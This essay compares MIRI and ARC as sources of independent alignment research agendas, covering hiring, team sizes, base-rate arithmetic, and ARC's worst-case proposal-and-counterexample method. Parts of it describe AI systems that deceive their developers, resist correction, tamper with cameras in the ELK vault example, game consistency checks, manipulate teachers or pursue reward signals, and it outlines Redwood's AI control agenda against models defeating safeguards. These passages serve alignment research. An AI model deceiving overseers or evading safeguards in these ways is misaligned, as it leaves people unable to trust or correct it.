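The workshops also brought in staff. Besides Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, who led the institute, nine researchers are listed as MIRI employees on the participant lists between 2015 and 2017: Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski, Benson-Tilsen, Sam Eisenstat and Ryan Carey. All except Carey first appear with a different affiliation. Garrabrant came from a doctoral programme in Los Angeles and Eisenstat from Twitter. Many therefore knew MIRI's problems and had begun to work on them before they took a job there.

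This makes it difficult to separate what MIRI taught its researchers from what they brought with them. Part of Demski's first workshop, in July 2013, was about his earlier work on assigning prior probabilities to logical statements. The participants proved that even if a method learns from examples and becomes certain of every true statement of the form "every number has property *P*", where a computer can check *P* for each number, it can still end up giving zero probability to some true statements of the more complicated form "for every number there is another number such that...". Demski was already working on a research problem before he came to MIRI, which made him more likely to have one when he left.

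People with less experience could take other routes. In July 2015, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, ran a three-week summer fellowship that MIRI considered relatively successful at recruiting staff. From 2018 the two organisations also ran workshops that introduced computer scientists to AI risk. They held eight in the first year. MIRI still needed recruits, although by then it had begun to keep much of its research private.

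The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI launched in November 2014, gave outsiders a place to publish partial results and get comments from the staff. The AI Alignment Forum replaced it in October 2018 and covered a much wider range of research. Having such a forum mattered a great deal to Kosoy, who lived outside the United States and had another job. She could work on the published problems, receive some funding as an associate, and post her results where MIRI's researchers would read them, so she already had readers by the time she had her own programme.

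Kosoy is the best evidence that open problem lists and a public forum can produce independent agendas, because she was never on MIRI's staff. The evidence for the workshops is weaker because MIRI invited people who were already interested and able, some of whom would probably have led research anyway.

Counting workshop guests as MIRI's descendants would also make ARC one of MIRI's successes and two of ARC's leaders MIRI alumni. Christiano, ARC's founder, attended seven of the 27 meetings, beginning with the first, and one in November 2017 was devoted to the overlap between his research and MIRI's. Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, attended two. That definition is too generous, but the shared attendance does show that the two groups were never separate samples.

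### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI had lost confidence in much of its research well before 2024. In December 2020 Soares wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. In the following years, MIRI let its researchers pursue the directions they thought best and kept funding agent foundations on a smaller scale, but its leaders did not think any of these directions promising enough to concentrate on.

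In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and that its members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI capabilities advanced, they became more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it a separate group with its own restricted funds and MIRI only as its legal and financial host, but decided against both.

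The researchers did not leave with a joint plan. Someone who was helping them find a new financial host commented under the newsletter that the arrangement would probably work for most of them, but that they had not agreed on a leadership structure or a shared agenda. He expected an umbrella organisation for individual researchers in the short term, and other commenters thought this would be better than pushing them to agree. A team that breaks up in this way can produce several small agendas.

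Demski spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on discussions about the team's future and then on applications for grants and jobs. In August he had been out of work for just over a month and had no funding, so he asked readers for monthly donations. People inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research. In 2025 he secured grants and donations for that year and the next, and by January 2026 he was raising money for 2027.

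Demski had co-written one of the best-known texts in the field and had been a familiar name in it for more than ten years, a reputation few departing theorists could match. David Matolcsi could not have made the same appeal when he left ARC. Demski's experience shows that an established theorist with a programme could raise money in 2025, but it is little evidence of what a newcomer could have raised.

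Eisenstat, another member of the old team, may be a second case. In 2026 Demski wrote that most of his hope for a better understanding of concepts came from Eisenstat's *Condensation*, a theory of how concepts organise information. The theory is distinct and could become an agenda that meets all four conditions, but it is not yet clear whether Eisenstat is leading a sustained programme around it.

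The closure also affects what the comparison with ARC measures. In 2024, MIRI's leaders stopped believing in the research while at least some of its researchers still did, so those researchers had to continue the work elsewhere. At ARC, a theorist who believes in the research can stay. Had MIRI kept its team, Demski might be writing much the same papers today as a MIRI employee, and he would not count as an independent descendant. He is counted because of a management decision as well as his training at MIRI.

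### How much the numbers can show

Shallow Review, the website that accompanies Arb Research's survey, groups theoretical work from 2025 under nine headings. Four of them (agent foundations, tiling agents, the learning-theoretic agenda and natural abstractions) grew out of MIRI's questions or developed alongside them. Those four have 30 papers in total, while the heading for heuristic explanations, which covers ARC's programme, has five.

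Those totals measure how widely ideas spread, and much of that spread comes from people such as Kosoy and Wentworth who were never on MIRI's staff. The reviewers also spent only about two hours on each entry, and *Embedded Agency* had been available for three years before ARC published its first major report. Determining whether working at ARC makes people less likely to found an agenda requires comparing people who worked there with people who worked at MIRI.

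If each person who leaves a group has the same chance *p* of founding a research agenda, and their choices are independent, the chance that none of *n* leavers founds one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 8, this is about 17%, so that outcome would be mildly surprising. But ARC has only two or three former theorists who have been away long enough to judge: Christiano, Matolcsi and perhaps Mark Xu.

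*p* is the harder number to find. An estimate based on a list of well-known MIRI alumni will be far too high, because people remember those who lead research. Rice's database ties 178 people to MIRI, but it includes advisers, volunteers and administrators. Dividing a handful of successes by 178 would give a rate of a few per cent, which would not measure how often theorists succeed.

The nine researchers on the workshop lists are a fairer group, because they were listed for the jobs they held at the time, not for what they did later. All nine appear to have left, although the dates for Fallenstein and Benson-Tilsen are uncertain. Two, Demski and Critch, clearly lead or have led independent agendas, so *p* is 2/9, or 22%. If Demski is not counted as leading one, *p* is 1/9. If Garrabrant, Taylor and Eisenstat all qualify as well as Demski and Critch, it is 5/9. The table gives the chance that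 ARC would produce no independent agendas if the people who left it founded them at MIRI's rate.

| MIRI researchers with an agenda | Chance of none if ARC has two leavers | Chance of none if ARC has three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 79% | 70% |
| 2 of 9 | 60% | 47% |
| 5 of 9 | 20% | 9% |

On the middle estimate, a record like ARC's would occur about half the time even if the two groups did not differ. On the count most generous to MIRI, the chance is still 9%. Christiano is also an odd person to include, because he founded ARC and its training cannot explain what he did after he left. Without him, only one or two cases remain.

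These figures treat MIRI's rate as known, but it also comes from a very small group. To allow for luck in both groups, we can assign the two successes at random among all twelve leavers, nine from MIRI and three from ARC. Both go to MIRI's researchers 55% of the time. With five successes, all five go to MIRI's researchers 16% of the time. ARC's underlying rate could also be quite high. If a little over 60% of its leavers founded agendas in the long run, a group of three would still include no founders about 5% of the time.

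If departing ARC theorists founded agendas at a rate of 2/9, twelve would have to leave without founding one before the chance of that result fell below 5%. ARC's whole public record includes only nine theorists, which is too few for statistically strong evidence.

The comparison is weaker still because the former MIRI researchers have had more time to build something. Taylor and LaVictoire left MIRI more than nine years ago, and Critch moved to CHAI almost nine years ago. Together with Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat, they have had about 35 years outside MIRI. Christiano, Matolcsi and Xu have had at most six and a half years outside ARC combined. If new agendas appeared at a constant rate per year, two in 35 years from former MIRI researchers would imply about 0.4 from former ARC researchers so far, and a roughly 70% chance of none. The constant rate is a crude assumption, because a researcher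 who wants to start a programme may do so immediately. But people can also take years to find a problem. Critch's survey appeared about three years after he went on leave.

ARC is a little over five and a half years old. MIRI reached the same age, counting from its first research workshop, in the summer of 2018. By then Critch had been at CHAI for only a few months, Taylor had been independent for about a year, and Garrabrant and Demski were still on MIRI's staff. Few if any agendas led by former MIRI theorists would have met the four conditions at that point.

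The arithmetic also depends on people deciding independently. Several MIRI theorists lost their jobs together and for the same reason, so their decisions to continue were linked. A single event like this can make a group look productive or unproductive for years. ARC has had no comparable event, and its plans to grow quickly make one unlikely soon.

Some MIRI alumni are less well known. LaVictoire attended about three-quarters of the workshops for which MIRI lists participants, yet he rarely appears in accounts of what its researchers did next. Rice's database connects Benjamin Mann, once at MIRI, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ben Weinstein-Raun with Ought and Redwood Research, two organisations that work on making AI useful and safe. People from MIRI therefore also commonly join someone else's organisation.

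The usual list of candidates also omits at least one large success. Buck Shlegeris worked at MIRI before he helped found Redwood Research, and he now sits on ARC's board. Researchers working on Redwood's main agenda, AI control, assume that a model may already be misaligned and trying to defeat its developers' safeguards, and they look for ways to get useful work from it without letting it do serious damage. The agenda has its own problem statement, has lasted for years and is based outside MIRI. Like Hubinger's programme, it is mostly empirical, so it does not change the count of theoretical agendas. A count of all research agendas would add both men's programmes to MIRI's total, but it would also have to add METR to ARC's. It would also have to take into account everyone else MIRI hired in the same period, including engineers whose later careers few people have followed.

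## How ARC's theory team hired

ARC found its recruits through open applications, trial visits and personal contacts, whereas MIRI met many of its future staff at workshops on its published problems. ARC took on very few people, mostly mathematicians, physicists or computer scientists who came to work on a problem ARC had already chosen. This could help explain why ARC produced few independent research agendas, because a small intake leaves few people who could start one, and ARC may also have selected people who were less likely to want to.

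### The rounds of 2021 and 2023

ARC opened its first hiring round in December 2021. Above all, it wanted people who were excited by the kind of work in its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK): proposing algorithms and finding cases where they fail. It hoped for "creative and generative" applicants, who might already have their own ideas about ELK, and saw it as a plus if they had thought about alignment for a long time. Experience designing algorithms or proving theorems also helped, but ARC didn't require a research background.

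Applicants went through a series of interviews, then did a paid day of sample work. ARC later cut the interviews to one two-hour conversation before a day at the office, and preferred a longer trial when the applicant could do one. It also offered internships at $15,000 a month. A prize competition for ELK proposals in early 2022 gave ARC another way to find people who were good at this kind of work.

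By the second hiring round, in June 2023, ARC had spent about a year on heuristic explanations and had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It therefore had "more of a need" than before for people with a strong theoretical background, whether or not they had worked on alignment. The first round had not required alignment work either, so the change was a greater emphasis on theoretical skill. In the 2023 announcement, ARC advised readers to look at its recent problems and judge whether they could contribute. It no longer asked for creative people with their own ideas about ELK.

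The 2023 process had three stages:

1. a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles
2. a 30-minute phone call on non-technical matters
3. a one-day interview at the office

When readers asked how hard the test was, ARC replied that the questions were generally easier than those in mathematical olympiads and within reach of graduates with a relevant background. It was looking for research ability, which it called "unfortunately very hard" to assess, so it also considered applicants' research records. Hiring was limited by how quickly the organisation could grow, not by a fixed number of posts, and ARC said it would very likely want to hire anyone it turned away for lack of capacity at a later date.

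New recruits would work on problems independently and check in with a research adviser, perhaps twice a week. ARC typically broke its larger questions into subproblems for them, so someone new to alignment could do useful mathematics before forming a view of the whole plan. ARC also wanted newcomers to help set its priorities, which the team often discussed at its weekly meeting.

In January 2024 ARC paused hiring without giving a reason and said it expected to resume in the second half of the year. Christiano, its founder, left that April, while hiring was still paused.

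### Visits before permanent posts

Most of ARC's researchers first came as visitors. In 2023 ARC offered visits of one to three months to see whether candidates would suit a full-time job, and expected to invite around half of them to stay. It thought it could make direct offers only to people with a clear research record. ARC still sets much higher requirements for anyone who wants to skip the visit.

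The Alignment Research Center's *Researcher*, a later job posting, exists in two undated versions. In one, ARC expected one third to one half of visitors to join, and in the other, around one half. ARC doesn't seem to have published how many visitors it invited to stay, how many people applied in any round, how many passed the test or how many turned down an offer.

Some people also came to ARC through someone they knew. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, the visiting physicist recalls meeting Mike Winer at a workshop on AI and physics, then taking him to dinner when Winer came to Yale to speak about ARC. The invitation followed that evening. In *AI chased me from academia*, another academic describes calling a friend at ARC, who provided a very long reading list. Recruiting through friends can find good mathematicians who would never have looked for an alignment job. It can also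 bring in people whose first understanding of the field comes from ARC.

### The route through MATS

The training programme MATS offers something close to a visit, but does much of the recruitment and support itself. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with ARC among the host groups. Fellows work full-time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants in recent cohorts. A fellow can therefore spend much longer on research than an ordinary ARC visitor without ARC creating a permanent post.

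For that summer, MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* listed six mentors and three essential requirements. Fellows needed the mathematical background of a strong undergraduate at a leading university. They had to be able to research productively without a formal problem statement, because ARC's researchers spend much of their time looking for the right way to formalise a problem. They also had to be potentially interested in joining ARC full-time by September 2027.

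The winter 2026 version of MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* made the ability to work without a formal problem statement only "preferred". Interest in ARC's higher-level agenda and skill at communicating about technical topics became essential. ARC's problem had become more concrete by then, which may explain the change, but neither ARC nor MATS gave a reason. In both versions, the mentor and the fellow choose a project together based on ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences.

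Competition for these places can be strong even for trained mathematicians. A postdoctoral researcher in integrable systems who wrote *ARC's research agenda* reached the second round for ARC's autumn 2026 stream but did not get a place. The stream's acceptance rate does not seem to be public.

### The size of the team

The table includes only permanent or full-time researchers. ARC also had up to three or four temporary members at a time, depending on the version of the later posting.

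| Date | Researchers | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 1 | Christiano |
| December 2021 | 2 | Christiano, Xu |
| June 2023 | 3 | Christiano, Xu, Hilton |
| Later posting, undated | 4 or 5, depending on the version | Not named |
| May 2026 | 6 | Hilton, Lecomte, Neyman, Robinson, Winer, Wilson Wu |
| September 2026 | 5 | Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte, Winer, Wilson Wu |

In the summer of 2026, Neyman and Robinson came off the team list and Christiano returned, so the team shrank by only one. The totals omit David Matolcsi, who joined and left between June 2023 and May 2026.

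Six of the nine known researchers joined permanently between June 2023 and September 2026, a little under two a year. If all six began as visitors for a few weeks or months, and half of ARC's visitors joined, ARC hosted about twelve visitors, of whom about six did not join. If a third joined, it hosted about eighteen, of whom about twelve did not join. Public sources name five visitors or collaborators who do not appear to have joined, so the estimate of six is plausible.

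### What a small intake explains

Hiring so few researchers would have kept the number of independent agendas low even if ARC had chosen and trained them perfectly. If each of the six recruits had the same two-in-nine chance of founding an agenda as the MIRI researchers on the workshop lists, the expected number of new agendas would be 1.3 once all six had left and had enough time. At most three have left, which lowers the expected number to about 0.7, and two of those three have had only a few months to start one.

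This explanation assumes nothing about the character of ARC's recruits, and the staff lists support it directly. Money was probably not the main reason ARC hired so few people. It offered most people between $150,000 and $400,000 a year from its first hiring round onwards, and in 2023 it said its limit was how fast it could absorb people. Supervision may have been part of that limit, since a team of three can't give many newcomers two meetings a week.

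On his return in August 2026, Christiano planned to hire more researchers. He was also recruiting a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of ARC's own research with AI. If the automation works, ARC could produce much more research without training many more people.

Even rapid hiring would take years to affect the number of independent agendas. Someone who joins in January 2027, stays two years and then starts a programme could not meet the one-year condition before January 2030.

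### Whether ARC selected people who solve set problems

The take-home test consists of puzzles that someone else has posed, so it is the obvious reason to suspect that ARC favoured problem-solvers. But requiring a minimum score reduces the share of people who pose good problems only if they tend to be worse at puzzles. If the two abilities are unrelated, that share will be the same among those who pass as among those who applied. If mathematical talent helps with both, the test may even raise it.

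The decision to apply probably filters people more strongly. Mathematicians who already have a favourite alignment problem have little reason to take a job on ARC's, so the job mostly suits those who want to help but have no problem in mind. In 2023, ARC had also published only part of the case for its work. One reader of that year's announcement asked why anyone would drop their current work for ARC's, and saw little reason beyond deference to a "vision" that ARC had not yet set out. An ARC researcher called this a reasonable view and hoped to write a fuller explanation within weeks. Until then, the job would have appealed most to people who trusted ARC's judgement or enjoyed the mathematics for its own sake.

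The ten-week visit is a further filter. ARC could see how well visitors worked on its questions, but they had little time to develop different ones. A visitor who came to believe that another problem mattered more would also have had good reason to leave before taking a permanent job, so the most independent-minded people may be among the visitors who never joined. MATS's requirement that fellows be open to a job at ARC favours people who might stay.

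Matolcsi was already very sceptical of ARC's agenda when he joined soon after the second round, which suggests that ARC did not hire only believers, though he stayed partly because he feared he would find no other work for a mathematician.

The MATS criteria also suggest that people don't divide neatly into those who pose problems and those who solve them. For the summer 2026 stream, ARC would not take anyone who couldn't work without a formally stated question, and finding the right formal version of a vague question is a large part of posing a problem. But the vague question still came from ARC. A person can be very good at turning "explain what this network does" into a precise conjecture without ever asking whether explaining networks is the best way to align them.

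Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, wanted different skills in his MATS fellows the same summer. MATS says fit for his stream is roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. A strong mathematician with no philosophy could be acceptable, but might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems were useful or interesting. Choosing a research agenda takes similar judgement. However, Demski's preferences in 2026 don't show how MIRI chose its staff a decade earlier, and MIRI also recruited people to work on problems it had already published.

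### What recruits brought with them

Most of ARC's recruits had already done research elsewhere. According to MATS, Jacob Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Victor Lecomte did his doctoral research at Stanford in computational complexity and other parts of theoretical computer science. At Columbia, Eric Neyman studied algorithmic Bayesian epistemology, which applies ideas from computer science to how people should form and combine beliefs. Winer came from statistical physics and George Robinson from algebraic number theory.

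Wilson Wu's background counts especially strongly against the claim that ARC hired people with no alternatives. He had worked on two other approaches to interpretability and could have continued with either, but he chose ARC. One approach uses compact proofs, which guarantee something about a network's performance with less computation than checking every input. The other uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the geometry of a model's parameters affects what it learns.

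These backgrounds suggest that ARC's recruits could probably choose problems as well as solve them. Doctoral students usually get help choosing a topic, but they also have to decide which questions within it are worth pursuing. A set theorist or number theorist may still lack a view of which alignment problem most needs a solution. Robinson's earlier field gave him powerful methods but no question about AI comparable to the one Demski brought to MIRI, which already belonged to MIRI's field.

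ARC could test for a selection effect with records it presumably has. The most useful comparison would be between applicants it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected or lacked the capacity to take. If the people it turned away later founded more agendas than those it hired, plausible causes would include ARC's hiring choices and the hires' time at ARC. To separate the two, ARC could check whether the people it hired had posed fewer original problems before applying than those it turned away. ARC has hired six people since mid-2023, so even complete records might not settle the question.

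## How the worst-case method works and what a researcher can take away from it

ARC's first theorists spent much of their time trying to refute their own ideas. They proposed a way to train an AI model, looked for any plausible story in which that training would produce a dangerous model, and started again when they found such a story. Someone who works like this for years may end up with many refutations and few results, which could help explain why people left ARC without agendas of their own. The method might also teach researchers to reject a new agenda before it has had time to develop.

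### Proposals and failure stories

Paul Christiano set out the method in *My research methodology* (2021). He wanted to avoid what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most techniques for avoiding it depend on facts about neural networks that nobody yet knows, such as what the networks learn, how they generalise and how they change as they grow. Christiano wanted algorithms that would work however those facts turned out, and that were competitive, so that developers would lose little by using them.

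The researcher alternates between proposing an alignment algorithm and telling a story about how it fails. The story can be unlikely as long as it is consistent with what researchers know about the world, and one such story is enough to reject the algorithm. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that his stories usually contain a few lines of code that a network might have learned, a simple imaginary world in which that code performs well, and an assumption about training that fits the evidence so far. He cuts the story down to the simplest conditions that still lead to disaster, then designs an algorithm for that case alone.

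A full round goes roughly like this:

1. Propose an algorithm, or a whole class of them.
2. Tell a story in which it trains a model that deceives its makers.
3. Add detail to the story, to find out whether it contradicts itself or anything known about the world.
4. If the story holds up, change the algorithm. If no better algorithm comes to mind, look for a flaw in the story again, or add an explicit assumption about the world that rules it out.

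In one of Christiano's stories, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. It never needs a concept such as "person", so people can't use its model to find out what is happening to anyone. The story turned out to be impossible, because the AI would have to simulate in detail the computer it was running on. But he couldn't rule out a revised version in which the AI uses a simpler model whose concepts are still foreign to people, so he went back to improving the algorithm.

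One example of an added assumption is what Christiano calls strategy stealing, roughly that people with aligned AI can compete for influence about as well as a misaligned AI can. He would then discard any story that violates this assumption.

The search can succeed in two ways. The researcher may find a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, and then build and test it. Or the failure stories may together explain why alignment could be impossible, which would at least show what any working approach must assume. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no known failure story at 25–50%.

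He also thought that this demanding problem might be easier in some ways than the practical one. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than measuring how it behaves. A theorist can also work with extreme toy cases instead of predicting what future AI will look like, because the algorithm is supposed to handle those cases too. The method is also attractive for safety reasons, because a technique that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, when there is little time left to find another.

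### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, applied the method to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows (ELK). They imagined a building, the SmartVault, where an AI operates a complicated security system to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage people would like.

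Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. The sequence with the best-looking footage might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Developers therefore want to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. People can label only the cases they understand, so they train the reporter on footage in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

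To find a counterexample, Christiano and his co-authors supposed that the predictor and the human labellers each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that their two networks are different. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human ones. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
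- A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Both reporters give the right answers on the training data, because people can always tell what happened there, so the honest one scores no better. If people make occasional mistakes, the human simulator even scores higher, because it copies the mistakes. Once a stronger AI tampers with the camera undetectably, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not show that training would produce this reporter, but under its rules the possibility is enough for a counterexample.

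One repair is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label the data. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. The observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one, so the training data distinguish them.

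This repair also fails, because the reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. Everything the operator can think of is within human understanding, so this reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator. But the AI might later corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the most thorough simulated human would miss this, and the reporter would again describe the diamond as safe.

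The authors went on to other repairs, including the following:

| Proposed repair | How it could still fail |
|---|---|
| AI assistants teach people more about the world before they label the data | The predictor may have knowledge that people and their assistants could acquire only at far greater cost |
| Developers search for the picture of the world that would help people predict best | That picture may have no variable for a diamond |
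| Training penalises complicated reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating it may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Training penalises reporters that compute a lot | Simulating a person may take less computation than translating a large predictor |
| People compare answers across many situations and penalise inconsistency | A bad reporter may find a cheap way to look consistent |

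Some of these failures are less conclusive than others. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not rule out that some clever set of training data would make the direct translator require much less computation than the human simulator, and leaves the question for further research. It also describes its argument against consistency checks as far from watertight. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

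### What the refutations leave behind

A commenter on *My research methodology* compared the method to a technique for designing programs. The goal is an algorithm that is safe in every plausible world. Nobody can check every world, so the researcher keeps a set of worlds where earlier proposals were unsafe. The next proposal must be safe in all of them. The researcher then looks for a new world where that proposal is unsafe, adds it to the set, and repeats.

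Under this procedure the researcher discards each *x* but keeps all of *Y*. Someone leaving ARC in 2022 would therefore have had few working algorithms, but a list of hard cases and a good sense of which proposals fail on each one. That knowledge is valuable to anyone who stays on the same problem, but it helps much less with a new one because most of the cases are about reporters and predictors.

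Some of the cases apply more widely. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski, who was then working on agent foundations at MIRI, treated the human simulator as one instance of a very general failure. Whenever people teach an AI through feedback, the feedback fits the behaviour they want, but it also fits a detailed model of how they give feedback. Any safety plan that relies on feedback must explain why the AI won't learn that model and start manipulating its teachers.

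Christiano and colleagues also expected failed repairs to be useful in practice, both by showing developers what to measure if they use those repairs anyway and by giving them alternatives to try if current methods start to fail. They thought a "best guess" approach to ELK would include many of the ideas they had rejected as worst-case solutions. A former ARC researcher could have built an experimental agenda around any of these ideas, but only by accepting a lower standard of success than ARC's.

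A refutation can also lead to a new problem, which is how Christiano found ELK, the first problem ARC worked on. He started with the idea of training AI on human judgements of predicted outcomes, but rejected it because the AI might create a convincing fiction. He then considered iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge harder and harder questions. This failed in a story where the AI's knowledge of the world was too complex to divide among assistants. A third approach, searching for models of the world that people could understand, failed because the best model might not contain human concepts, and that failure became the core of ELK.

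It took him a long time, though. He recalled discussing a hard case for amplification at a workshop, probably in 2016. In mid-2017 he still thought the approach might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He was doing applied research for much of that period, which slowed him down. Even so, a theorist who leaves ARC with one or two years' experience and no income can't count on finding a new problem in the same way.

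### How much of the method is on paper

Christiano published his method in the year he founded ARC, so ARC's researchers did not have to learn it only by watching him. This makes it harder to explain why they struggled to use it elsewhere. Ben Pace, who selected the post for promotion on the forum LessWrong, wrote that MIRI's *Embedded Agency* had taught him how to think productively about MIRI's problems by himself, and that Christiano's post had a similar effect for Christiano's problems. Judging by his account, both groups had explained their work well enough for outsiders to begin.

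Mark Xu wrote *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* because he thought the published accounts lacked detail about what a theorist does between proposing a solution and refuting it. He divides the work into four activities: deciding what should happen in realistic cases, turning that into requirements for much simpler cases, finding a general algorithm that meets them, and looking for cases where the algorithm does the wrong thing. A theorist typically spends a day or two on one activity and should start to worry after about three days.

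Xu's simple cases can be very simple. Let *d* be true if the diamond is in the vault, and let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be true if someone has hacked the first or second camera. The cameras show a diamond under these conditions:

camera 1 = *d* or *h*₁  
camera 2 = *d* or *h*₂

An honest reporter should answer *d*. "Both cameras show a diamond" is a bad substitute, because two hacks would make it true. Now suppose that a single hack, *h*, always affects both cameras. Each camera then shows a diamond if *d* or *h* is true. *d* and *h* have the same role in the formulas, so no rule based on the formulas alone can distinguish a real diamond from a hack. The theorist can now ask precisely what the toy model leaves out that would distinguish the two in a real vault.

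The essay is much more useful than a general instruction to look for counterexamples, but it has important gaps. Xu gives no detailed ELK examples of how to find an algorithm that handles the simple cases, or how to find where such an algorithm fails, because they would have needed too much context. He also says most of the essay's content came from long conversations with Christiano.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, noticed a similar gap in the comments on Christiano's post. He worried that, with any algorithm, nobody can fully control what a model learns or how it will behave in new circumstances. Since this worry applied to every proposal, he didn't see when a failure story was good enough to reject one. Christiano answered that a story must explain how the model thinks and why that leads it to do something terrible. He keeps adding detail until he finds that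 the story doesn't work or is fairly convinced that someone could fill in the rest. Shah accepted this as a method but thought it required a lot of intuition, and didn't feel he could do it himself.

ARC tested how well outsiders could play the game in early 2022, when it offered prizes for ELK proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. A winning proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had listed so far. The winners included Demski and Jacob Hilton, and Hilton later joined ARC.

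Demski proposed making small changes to the predictor's internal state that would change the reporter's answer to one question, then checking whether its other answers changed in a sensible way. ARC replied that a bad reporter could check whether one small part of that state had been altered and, if so, give the answers humans would expect in the imagined situation.

The competition shows that people could learn to propose solutions from a written report within weeks. ARC had already considered most of their approaches, which suggests that the entrants understood the problem well. The competition provides less evidence about whether they could judge failure stories, because ARC's staff made the final decisions and admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls".

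Demski also took the method further outside ARC than anyone else in this account. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* he presented it as a cooperative game in which a builder proposes plans and a breaker identifies which kinds won't work. He dropped the requirement that plans work in the worst case, so a builder could argue that a failure was improbable. He also used the game to find concepts that need clarifying, because players who keep getting stuck on words such as "agent" or "optimisation" learn which concepts they don't understand well.

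MATS job advertisements and a November 2025 essay of advice to alignment researchers later linked to Demski's post, which suggests that other researchers can adopt the method. But Demski already had his own research on trust between agents, and he added the game to it as a tool. He also considered the game close to ordinary philosophical method. If he is right, it probably doesn't explain why ARC's record differs from MIRI's.

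### Criticisms of the method

Christiano told AXRP that critics at AI companies and around MIRI both expected his search to go around in circles for years until he gave up. The researchers at AI companies tended to be more optimistic than he was about existing techniques, while those around MIRI were far more pessimistic. He expected the search to end with an algorithm that looked good on paper, but he thought that if the theory was going nowhere, he would pretty much know by the end of 2022 and could wind it down.

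ARC still has no algorithm that meets his standard, so the critics have been right about that so far. But the researchers kept working on the problem, restating it in a form that is easier to study mathematically, beginning with the work in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible because every algorithm must fail under some conditions. He replied that theoretical problems surprisingly often have either a solution or a clear explanation of why there isn't one. Worst-case alignment could be as hard as P versus NP, which remains unsolved, but he thought such problems were rare. He conceded that his problem was much less precise than typical problems in theoretical computer science, since nobody has defined a "plausible story", and that feasibility remained one of his biggest concerns.

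Critics also objected to the stories because no real neural network will think by running a tidy simulation of physics. Christiano agreed, but he expected powerful models to do some things that resemble simple reasoning, and he doubted that an alignment technique that failed on the simple version would work on the messy one. This is a reasonable defence of using simple cases to find flaws. It gives less support for rejecting a technique because of those flaws, since a real model might never be in the situation where the technique fails.

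Wei Dai, a cryptographer by background, asked why the history of cryptography did not make Christiano more pessimistic. Cryptographers also began with informal stories about how an attacker might learn a secret and gradually turned them into definitions, but real systems with security proofs have still failed. Christiano thought that theorists could usually have described those attacks in advance if anyone had asked, and suspected that the systems' developers hadn't made security a priority. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through cases where expert analyses had been subtly wrong.

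Another commenter, who had designed safety mechanisms for AI agents, objected to the standard itself. He argued that someone can always invent an unlikely story in which a mechanism fails, so designers should try to make the risk low and support that claim with experiments. He asked whether "this error is very unlikely" could count as an assumption under Christiano's rules. No reply from Christiano appears below the question. If he had said yes, many more partial solutions would have met the standard.

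A critic of Demski's version similarly complained that players who keep adapting to speculative dangers end up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was an AI that has learned from ordinary text and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. A breaker would object that the AI might learn to pursue the reward signal instead, and the players would then abandon this simple approach for something elaborate. The critic wanted them to run experiments to find out when an AI actually learns to pursue the reward signal. Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument, and that players should return to earlier ideas when they get stuck. He suspected that players who didn't were playing badly, rather than that the game was at fault.

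### Whether the method discourages new agendas

A new research agenda usually begins as a vague idea about a class of solutions, and Christiano's method tests such ideas especially harshly. When he doesn't yet have a failure story for a class of algorithms, he looks for one that rules out the whole class. A researcher trained this way could easily abandon in the first week an idea that would have become useful after a year of work.

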